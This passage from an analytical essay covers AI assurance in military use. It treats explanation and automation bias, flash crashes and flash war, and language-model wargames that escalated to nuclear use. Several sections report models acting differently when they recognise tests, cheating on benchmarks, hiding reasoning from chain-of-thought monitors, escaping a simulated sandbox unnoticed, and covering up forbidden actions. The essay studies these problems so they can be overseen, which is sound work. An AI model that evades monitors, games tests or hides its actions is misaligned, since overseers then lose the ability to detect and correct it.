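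When a score is flawed and nobody corrects it, optimising harder can lower real performance while the score keeps rising, sometimes with little warning, and a more capable system that exploits the flaw can do more damage. The evidence of 2026 is consistent with this claim, but not with the broader claim that more capable systems are more misaligned. The problem can occur without failures becoming more frequent, and a programme that counts only visible failures could miss it entirely.

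A test organisation could still use the growth curve for faults it can recognise. It would need to start a new curve whenever developers replaced or retrained the model, and to keep a separate measure not used in training. For the ranking tool, that measure could come from an experienced officer who picks the day's ten most important targets without seeing the tool's scores.

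## Assurance as explanation for operators

Testers can check the ranking tool against an officer's own list of targets, but the analysts who use it every day have no such list. They have to decide whether to trust each recommendation, and defence writers who discuss assurance are mostly discussing that decision. Researchers and safety engineers use the word for other things.

### Three uses of one word

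DeepMind's team used "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system. Monitoring includes inspecting the system to predict what it will do. The inspector can be a researcher, an operator or another program, so this kind of assurance does not depend on what any particular user believes.

Assurance in safety engineering usually produces a document that states a claim, for example that a train's automatic brakes are safe enough for a certain line. The document divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as test results and failure analyses. Reviewers who did not build the brakes then look for gaps. A system can run for years without harm and still lack assurance in this sense if nobody can explain in writing why it should remain safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the principles of classical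 assurance for computer systems that pose significant risks and considers how to apply them to AI.

Defence analysts focus on the operator. They want soldiers to trust a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, calls appropriate trust. CNAS (2023) described the aim more broadly as greater confidence that military AI is acting as designed. Even this broader aim does not cover the ranking tool, which acts exactly as designed.

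A mine-clearing robot inside a strong fence can have a good safety argument even if no one understands its software and its operator hates using it, because the robot cannot reach anybody.

### A tanker, an ambulance service and an autopilot

Arnold and Toner start from DeepMind's meaning of assurance and shift the focus to operators. They point out that nobody can test every case, and suggest that people could anticipate a system's behaviour if they knew why it acts as it does. They then discuss badly designed screens and users who stop checking a machine that seems reliable.

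Two of their three stories are about such users. In one, a shipping company fits its tankers with a vision system that spots obstacles in fog better than any sailor, so captains sometimes skip the extra lookout. One night the system misses half-submerged debris off Florida, for reasons the company still doesn't understand, and the ship spills carcinogenic chemicals. In the other, New York's hospitals use software called Routr to send ambulances wherever there are free beds. It works well until 1 January, when it starts sending the whole city's calls to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well.

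In the remaining story, faulty wiring misleads an airliner's autopilot, which banks hard on the approach to Dallas. The pilots do try to intervene by pulling on the control wheel, but a "smart stabilization" feature softens sudden inputs, and the plane hits a hotel.

Each meaning of assurance would call for a different remedy.

| Story | Monitoring and control | Safety argument | Operator's trust |
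|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker | A separate sensor that catches what the vision system misses | An analysis of what happens when the system misses an object, which would show how much depends on the lookout | Captains keep the lookout, however good the system seems |
| Ambulances | An automatic alert when a few hospitals get most of the calls | Evidence that the software copes with a change of year | Dispatchers overrule routing that looks absurd |
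| Autopilot | A switch that turns the stabilisation feature off | An analysis of the feature when the heading sensor is wrong | Nothing to add, since the pilots already distrusted it |

Explaining the system's output would have helped in only one of these cases. If Routr had shown that it was treating every hospital outside Queens as full, the dispatchers could have called one to check. The tanker's system gave no alarm, so there was no output to explain. The pilots knew the autopilot was wrong and needed it to disengage.

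Arnold and Toner introduce the autopilot story by warning that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. The story covers only resistance by design. Engineers added the stabilisation feature for a good reason, and real aircraft have similar features. Airbus sets limits that its pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override its limits.

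A designed feature has a manual, an owner and code that engineers can change. Resistance to control that a system learned in training would be spread across its parameters, and investigators might not know it was there. In 2021 there was probably no real accident caused by learned resistance to use as an example. Still, a reader who remembers the autopilot will think of resistance to control as a mistake by the people who designed the controls.

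### DARPA's programme

DARPA had already made explanation a research goal. It conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the goal as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its examples are an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know when it will cope.

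Eleven teams built tools, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work. In DARPA's illustration, an ordinary classifier labels a picture as a cat with probability 0.93, while an explainable one also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and marks the parts of the picture it relied on.

The teams explained their models in different ways. Raytheon BBN matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Rutgers chose examples from the training data that would best teach a user how the model decides. The Palo Alto Research Center built an interface that divided a simulated drone's flight into segments the user could review one at a time. Other methods left the original model unchanged and trained a simpler one to imitate it. The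 simpler model is easier to understand, but it only approximates the original and may misrepresent it in the unusual cases where a user most needs an accurate explanation.

Gunning and Aha insisted that an explanation be judged by what it does for a person. Their plan compared people using a system with full, partial, or no explanations, and included a control group using a conventional system. Evaluators would measure how well users did the task and whether they liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do next, and knew when not to trust it. The plan was unusually demanding for its time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on how explanations affect people working with machines, notes that very few earlier studies in the field had used human participants.

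### What explanations did for users

The programme eventually studied about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them guided by a researcher and 10,800 working alone, for example online. Matt Turek of DARPA summarised the results in 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. They could also slow users down or worsen their performance, because reading an explanation takes mental effort.

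If explanations help most when the system is wrong, they could reduce blind trust. But Turek's summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects, and a preference for explanations is not evidence of better judgement.

In one of the programme's medical studies, Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists chest images along with examples that explained why an algorithm had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than the patient's condition. By DARPA's measures this was a success, because they understood the system. However, a doctor who can predict the algorithm's answer but not the patient's condition cannot tell when the algorithm is wrong.

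Overall accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, and an analyst can accept or reject each one.

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| With persuasive explanations | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The analyst now makes six more correct decisions overall but also approves 12 wrong strikes instead of 10. If a study reported only the overall gain, the explanations would look useful. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how serious it is to miss a target and who would be harmed by a wrong strike. An evaluation of trust therefore has to report missed targets and wrong strikes separately.

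Hamid, Dodge and colleagues point out that the usual ways of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behaviour can mislead researchers about how well people understand it. They used a newer measure with 69 participants to find out which people an explanation served well, and when. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of DARPA's teams, concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to their setting. So a tool that helps an image analyst may not help a gunner, and an army would have to repeat the experiment for each.

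Some of the programme's results had little to do with operators. A technique from Berkeley used explanations to check whether a classifier was using the right parts of a picture, and to correct it when it wasn't. This raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on similar types of aircraft and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds. A Carnegie Mellon tool let people search image classifiers for hidden faults that an attacker had planted, and as of September 2020 a person with the tool did better than automated detectors alone. This is close to what DeepMind meant by monitoring, because the person was examining the model itself, though the inspectors knew what sort of fault they were looking for.

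### Automation bias

CSET returned to the tanker captain's problem in November 2024. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and look for its causes in the user, the system's design and the organisation that runs it. The bias can produce errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction.

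Tesla is their example for users. In 2016, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more alerts, but drivers did not have to read the instructions.

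Trained professionals have similar trouble. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner made its speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the plane. The computer warned them as they did so, but there were so many other alerts that it was very hard to see what was happening. Automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying in difficult conditions.

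The military comparison is the most useful part of the study because it covers similar air-defence systems in two services with opposite habits. The Army trained Patriot crews to react fast and trust the system, with the results seen in 2003. The Navy trained crews of its AEGIS system to make the decisions themselves, and several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft. In 1988 the AEGIS cruiser *Vincennes* nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

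Arnold and Toner had drawn on the *Vincennes* for their missile-defence story, in which software misreads its inputs. On this later account, the crew made the mistake, not the software, so the case is a poor model for a robustness failure. It also complicates efforts to fix automation bias by teaching crews to be sceptical, because the Navy's crew did not take in correct output, whereas the Army's crews had trusted a system that was wrong.

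Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular review of the rules for using these systems. These recommendations are sensible, and an armed force could start on them immediately. They also treat assurance mainly as a matter of human performance. Stein takes this view explicitly in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), calling automation bias a "human–organizational reliability problem" instead of a failure of AI models. He reports evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that even very accurate systems lead experts to check less, consider fewer possibilities and miss more errors when the automation fails.

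### A good explanation for every truck

Even if the ranking tool explained its choices perfectly, the commander would still get a list of ten supply trucks and no command posts. For each truck, the tool would show the analyst the wheels, the cargo cover and the road to the front. The analyst would be right to believe these explanations, because every truck is real, so there would be no automation bias.

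Language models may also behave differently in use than they do in front of testers. Even an honest explanation of a single answer cannot settle whether a model will, because the question concerns what it would do in other circumstances. The possibility weakens the testing that is supposed to support the operator, since engineers cannot assume, as they can with a radar, that a language model does not detect when it is being tested.

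On some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being evaluated more than 80 per cent of the time, against under 10 per cent for its predecessor. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of the situations it takes to be real, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction r of tests. The testers will then measure a rate of

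(1 − r) × m

If m, the rate at which a model misbehaves in use, is 10 per cent, a model that recognises one test in ten and behaves well in those tests will appear to misbehave 9 per cent of the time. A model that recognises eight in ten will appear to misbehave 2 per cent of the time. The second model looks more than four times safer, although both misbehave equally often in use.

The assumption that a model always behaves perfectly under test is extreme, and a model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. The test-awareness figures alone do not show whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. But Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, so test awareness does affect behaviour in at least one setting.

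### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles the explanation that DARPA wanted to give users, but safety researchers mostly use it for monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) proposed reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They said this method lets some misbehaviour through and might be fragile, since developers' choices could weaken it.

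In practice, another model usually reviews an agent's actions and reasoning and can block the agent before it does harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that people need to be able to intervene, which brings the idea very close to what DeepMind called "assurance" in 2018.

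OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe. Assurance in the safety engineer's sense therefore depends partly on assurance in DeepMind's sense, which includes monitoring. If monitoring gets weaker, so does the safety case, regardless of what operators think of the product.

There are several signs that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more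 intelligent, because better initial training lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and later training can increase their control over what they do write. The paper stresses that measures of both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

AISI had reached a similar expectation in May in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews, presented in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Its December results come from testing models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

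The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning content they were told to omit, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words.

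In another test, researchers told models to try to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of the runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the cases where escape required the most complicated actions.

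These tests measure what models can do when instructed, with the developers' safeguards off, and AISI has no figures on how often models do such things unprompted. The tests still matter to a military buyer, who needs to know whether the monitor would work when needed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that models do not always behave as intended. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no method that can fully replace reading a model's reasoning, and no sign that the trend toward harder monitoring will reverse by itself.

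### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to inspect the model's internal activity through interpretability research, the subject of CSET's 2021 brief on assurance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and now focuses on solving particular safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

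Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss it. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

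Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more practical than a complete account of its mechanisms, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their output goes to investigators or automated monitors examining what the model was doing, whereas DARPA had in mind an analyst who wanted to know why the software had picked out a certain truck.

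Security writers have begun to take up this older sense of assurance, though so far mostly for software agents rather than weapons. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's break-outs, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that AI must remain open to scrutiny as it becomes more capable.

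An armed force that wants this kind of assurance will have trouble getting it alone. If it uses a closed commercial model, it normally sees the answers and perhaps some of the written reasoning, but not the internal activity. It can train its own analysts to question the model's answers, but it has to rely on the developer, or on a body like AISI, to find out whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

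## Emergent behaviour and flash war

Even an armed force that knew everything about its own model would not know how that model would behave against an enemy's model, because it could not test the two together beforehand. Security writers call the surprises that might result "emergent behaviour". Machine-learning researchers often use the same phrase for something that happens to a single model during training.

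### What "emergent" can mean

Emergent behaviour can arise in at least four ways. Parts of one system can interact unexpectedly, as a seal and two valves did at Three Mile Island. Similarly, drones that each follow simple rules can, as a swarm, do something that none of the rules describes. Rival systems can react to each other. An agent can discover a strategy in training, like the simulated car that parked on the slip road to raise the average speed. A larger model can have an ability that smaller versions lacked, which the CNAS primer *Catalyzing Crisis* calls an emergent capability. "Emergent misalignment", the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, also comes from learning.

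| Where the behaviour comes from | Example | Does it depend on learning? | Who could find it before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one system interacting | Three Mile Island | No | The owner, by testing the whole system |
| Rival systems interacting | Two booksellers' pricing programs | No | Neither side alone |
| A strategy discovered in training | The car on the slip road | Yes | The owner, with a measure separate from the reward |
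| An ability that appears with scale | A large model solves problems that a small one could not | Yes | The developer, by testing each new model |

In his 2016 paper, Scharre discussed neural networks that misread images, but said little about strategies that a system might discover for itself. He thought it clear that systems with "learning, evolutionary, or emergent behavior" could surprise people, and argued that complicated rule-based software could too. One of his examples was the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when all the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line because of a fault that testing had missed.

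This emphasis was reasonable when most military software followed written rules, but it meant that security analysts based their theory of unexpected behaviour mainly on machines that do not learn. Imbrie and Kania, who did not define the term, also warned about interactions among deployed systems.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's main example of rival systems interacting is the events of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed them in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

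Traders were already nervous about European government debt when an investment firm with a $75 billion portfolio decided to protect itself by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A sale of that size would normally have taken several hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

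High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions, so their programs soon began selling, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, and the original program responded by placing more sell orders, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) explains. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

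A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can feed itself. Suppose V contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 0.09V in the next, and each of those contracts then changes hands k times. These trades alone produce a volume of

0.09 × k × V

which is larger than V when k is more than about 11. Beyond that point, the program's own sales are enough to make it sell more each minute, even if nobody else wants to trade.

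An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the contracts began to recover. By then the selling had spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared.

CME, which runs the exchange where the contracts trade, rejected the emphasis on one sale. In a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of that day's 5.7 million and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The second figure proves little, because a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume will end up with a share of about 9 per cent however much extra trading it provokes.

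Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Scharre therefore allows that someone may have exploited the programs' predictable behaviour, which would make the standard example of an unintended interaction partly an attack.

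### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre was already relating the crash to weapons in 2015. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* describes a scenario in which many autonomous weapons malfunction at once, causing friendly fire, civilian deaths or, at worst, a "flash war". It recommends "human circuit breakers", meaning people who can halt a system when it starts to fail.

That version treats two different dangers as one. Many copies of one weapon might share a fault, or opposing weapons might provoke each other even when all of them work properly. Only the second danger resembles the crash. The 2016 paper distinguishes them more clearly, listing unanticipated interactions between adversaries' systems as a separate risk, alongside hacking and false signals.

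The argument for flash war starts from the premise that faster reactions help to win battles, which gives each side a reason to automate. Each side also keeps its software secret, because an enemy who can predict a system can trick it. Neither side can therefore test how the two systems will behave together, and when they meet, they may react to each other too fast for people to follow. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when this happens, but Scharre writes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". He repeated the point two years later in a Foreign Policy article, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), writing that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

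### The $23 million book about flies

The crash is a messy example because human traders, market worries and possibly a manipulator all played a part. A much clearer example involves two booksellers on Amazon. In April 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the only two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each.

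Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the rules by watching the prices change. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If bordeebook's price is p, then after one round it is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × p ≈ 1.2684p

so each round raised the price by about 27 per cent. Eisen's figures fit this exactly. One of the first prices he recorded for bordeebook was $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds take that to about $23.7 million, the peak on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. It cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's fell to $134.97.

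Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy. It had excellent customer ratings, and it could charge enough to cover buying profnath's copy if anyone placed an order. Neither program malfunctioned, and nothing in Eisen's account suggests that either had learned anything. The prices rose because the product of the two factors was greater than 1, and neither seller could have known that from its own factor alone.

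Either seller could have prevented the spiral by setting a maximum price. In that sense both programs were incompletely specified, though this did no harm until they interacted. A seller could also have found the problem by testing its program against a range of simulated competitors. Militaries can run similar tests, although they have to guess how the enemy's software works.

### Hazard and time

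Scharre's account of damage explains why the booksellers' loop did little harm while the stock market's was an emergency. Damage potential depends on what he calls inherent hazard, the harm a system can do if it performs its task wrongly in a given place, and on the time between the start of a failure and a person's correction. The booksellers' hazard was close to zero because nobody had to buy the book. If the spiral began at about $135, the price needed 51 daily rounds to reach its peak, so the mistake may have gone uncorrected for seven weeks. In the stock market the hazard was enormous, and an automatic pause took effect before people intervened.

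The time before a person can intervene depends on the form of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval after each task, so a person can stop it after one mistake. A supervised weapon continues unless somebody intervenes, and nobody can stop a fully autonomous one until it has finished. Scharre warns that supervision can be a formality. A steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger at motorway speed only "the illusion of control", though it might be useful at walking pace.

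A single faulty weapon does harm roughly in proportion to its rate of fire and the time before someone intervenes, until it runs out of ammunition. In a feedback loop, the harm can compound, so delay matters much more. Twenty rounds of growth at the booksellers' rate multiply the starting value by about 116. At one round a day, a seller has almost three weeks to prevent that, but at one round a second, an operator has 20 seconds, and most of the increase comes in the last few.

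### How far the comparison holds

A runaway loop is less likely in war than in a stock market because weapons have to travel. A missile flying at 2,000 metres per second, roughly the speed of the Scuds in 1991, takes two and a half minutes to cover 300 kilometres, whereas the high-frequency traders exchanged their 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds. A few rounds of missile attacks would take several minutes, which is too short for a cabinet meeting but perhaps long enough for a duty officer to stop the next launch. The delay limits the number of rounds but not their size, since a program could order 100 launches before the first missile landed. Cyberattacks and jamming involve little such delay.

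Governments also restrict what their weapons may do alone. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision. Forces mostly use them against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, with people close enough to disconnect them. Two such systems facing each other across a border would have no targets until something crossed it. The danger rises if governments send armed autonomous drones on patrol during a crisis, which Scharre thought plausible because an uncrewed patrol puts no crew at risk.

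A human operator can act as a circuit breaker. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off-limits, but a person still approves every target. That approval keeps engagements separate, so one mistake does not automatically lead to another.

Other differences between war and markets make a military loop more dangerous. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. A market regulator has authority over every trader, but no one has authority over rival governments, which can at best telephone each other. Scharre points out that Soviet officers could have called the Pentagon during the false alarm of 1983. The United States would have denied even a real launch, so they would have learned almost nothing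 from a denial.

Circuit breakers also have limited value. Regulators extended them after 2010, yet on one day in August 2015 price swings tripped more than 1,000 across several exchanges. The breakers contained these sudden falls but did not prevent them.

Scharre's paper contains no case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating against each other. The closest is an incident in 2003, the day after the Patriot shot down the Tornado, when another Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died. Each side treated the other as a threat because of what a machine had done or reported, but a person fired, and the two were allies. A war between great powers seems unlikely to start this way within seconds while people still authorise most attacks. A rapid local exchange between drones, or between programs attacking and defending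 computer networks, is easier to imagine.

### Language models play at war

Researchers can now study escalation between AI systems by having language models play the leaders of rival countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such experiments. The same model played all eight invented nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. After each turn, another model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that the game was a simulation.

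"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model helpful and less harmful in simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a crisis. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes giving deterrence or the advantage of striking first as the reason.

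Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results. Elbaum and Panter later found that adding a short passage about de-escalation to the prompt more than halved the escalation scores in a similar game. The five models are also long out of date, and because one model plays all eight nations, it is hard to separate the effect of interaction from that model's own tendencies.

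Payne's 21 nuclear crises, by contrast, mostly had different models play each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the software replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that player learned that the escalation was unintended.

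The table shows how often each model reached at least the level named.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

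Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one of the three cases where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice in these cases, but the main text makes clear that it was not. Both cases resemble the missile-defence accident that Arnold and Toner invented, except that GPT-5.2 had already escalated the crisis close to all-out war.

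Several features of the design probably encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, though a real nuclear war might not have one. The instructions gave one country a risk-taking leader, and some scenarios told the model that its opportunity might not come again. Gemini's remarks that its reputation for unpredictability was useful may partly repeat those instructions. Payne notes that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the scenario. There were only 21 games across seven scenarios, so chance could account for some of the differences between models.

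None of this changes the main finding that capable models did not treat nuclear weapons as unusable. Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, though the models' behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. But nobody intends to let these models command a nuclear force, and as advisers they would influence decisions only if officials listened to them.

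These experiments test whether automated opponents escalate, which is only part of the flash war argument. They do not reproduce the time pressure of a flash war, because a person could have read every move and stopped the game after any turn.

The games do show behaviour emerging from the interaction between rivals. When Claude played itself, one side used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side used them until turn 6, and the game continued to the 40-turn limit. Against other models in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to escalate, and it lost every time. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 play only against itself would not have predicted these losses.

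The games may also reflect strategies that the models learned in training. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in most cases. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could see the record. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. His experiment did not compare the same model before and after the relevant training, which would be needed to test this, or versions of different sizes, which would be needed to show that the behaviour appeared with scale.

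### What circuit breakers cannot catch

Security analysts kept the idea that systems can cause harm together even when none is faulty. It suited them because Perrow had already described unexpected interactions in power stations, and they already studied competition between rivals. They largely stopped using "emergent behaviour" to mean a single system finding a strategy its designers never considered. That idea survived under other names, such as specification gaming, in papers that usually discussed other accidents.

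The difference affects which safeguards work. Suppose profnath had replaced its simple rule with a program trained to maximise profit. Because bordeebook always charged 27 per cent more, the program could learn that it would remain the cheaper seller at any price, and charge as much as buyers would pay. A maximum price of $200 would have ended the 2011 spiral harmlessly, but the trained program would charge $200, if buyers were willing, for as long as bordeebook kept its rule.

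A patrol drone could learn something similar. If its developers rewarded it in simulation for keeping foreign aircraft out of a disputed area, it might learn to fly straight at them because their software made them turn back. Against a rival with different software, the same manoeuvre might draw fire. A human circuit breaker who approves every shot would not prevent this, because the drone would draw fire without shooting.

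## What official defence documents kept

An official who wanted to stop a patrol drone from learning to fly straight at foreign aircraft would need a rule that covers the case, and think tanks cannot make rules. Contractors, test teams and commanders work from principles, directives, definitions and statutes. If those texts don't mention a category of failure, it is easy to leave out of a contract or a test plan.

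### The principles of 2020

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, covering combat and non-combat work. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended them the previous October. The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* gives the need to keep a competitive advantage in AI among its reasons, so the department's concern with rivals is not new.

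The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be reliable, a system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. The document does not use the word "robustness" and instead relies on these limits on use.

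The word "assurance" appears next to testing in one principle, in roughly the sense safety engineers use. Two other principles cover what DeepMind means by the word. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant staff understand the technology, and the "governable" principle requires that people can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The governable principle also comes closest to specification. It calls for systems that "fulfill their intended functions" and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". This covers the cleaning robot that blocks its own camera, whether it malfunctioned or followed a bad score, because nobody intended that behaviour. Such breadth is useful in a principle but gives a test team little help, since somebody has to notice the unintended behaviour first. For example, nobody would think of switching off a ranking tool if analysts confirmed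 its recommendations more often every week.

The department adopted these principles well over a year before Arnold and Toner's brief, so the missing vocabulary does not mean that officials considered the three categories and rejected them.

### Rules for testers

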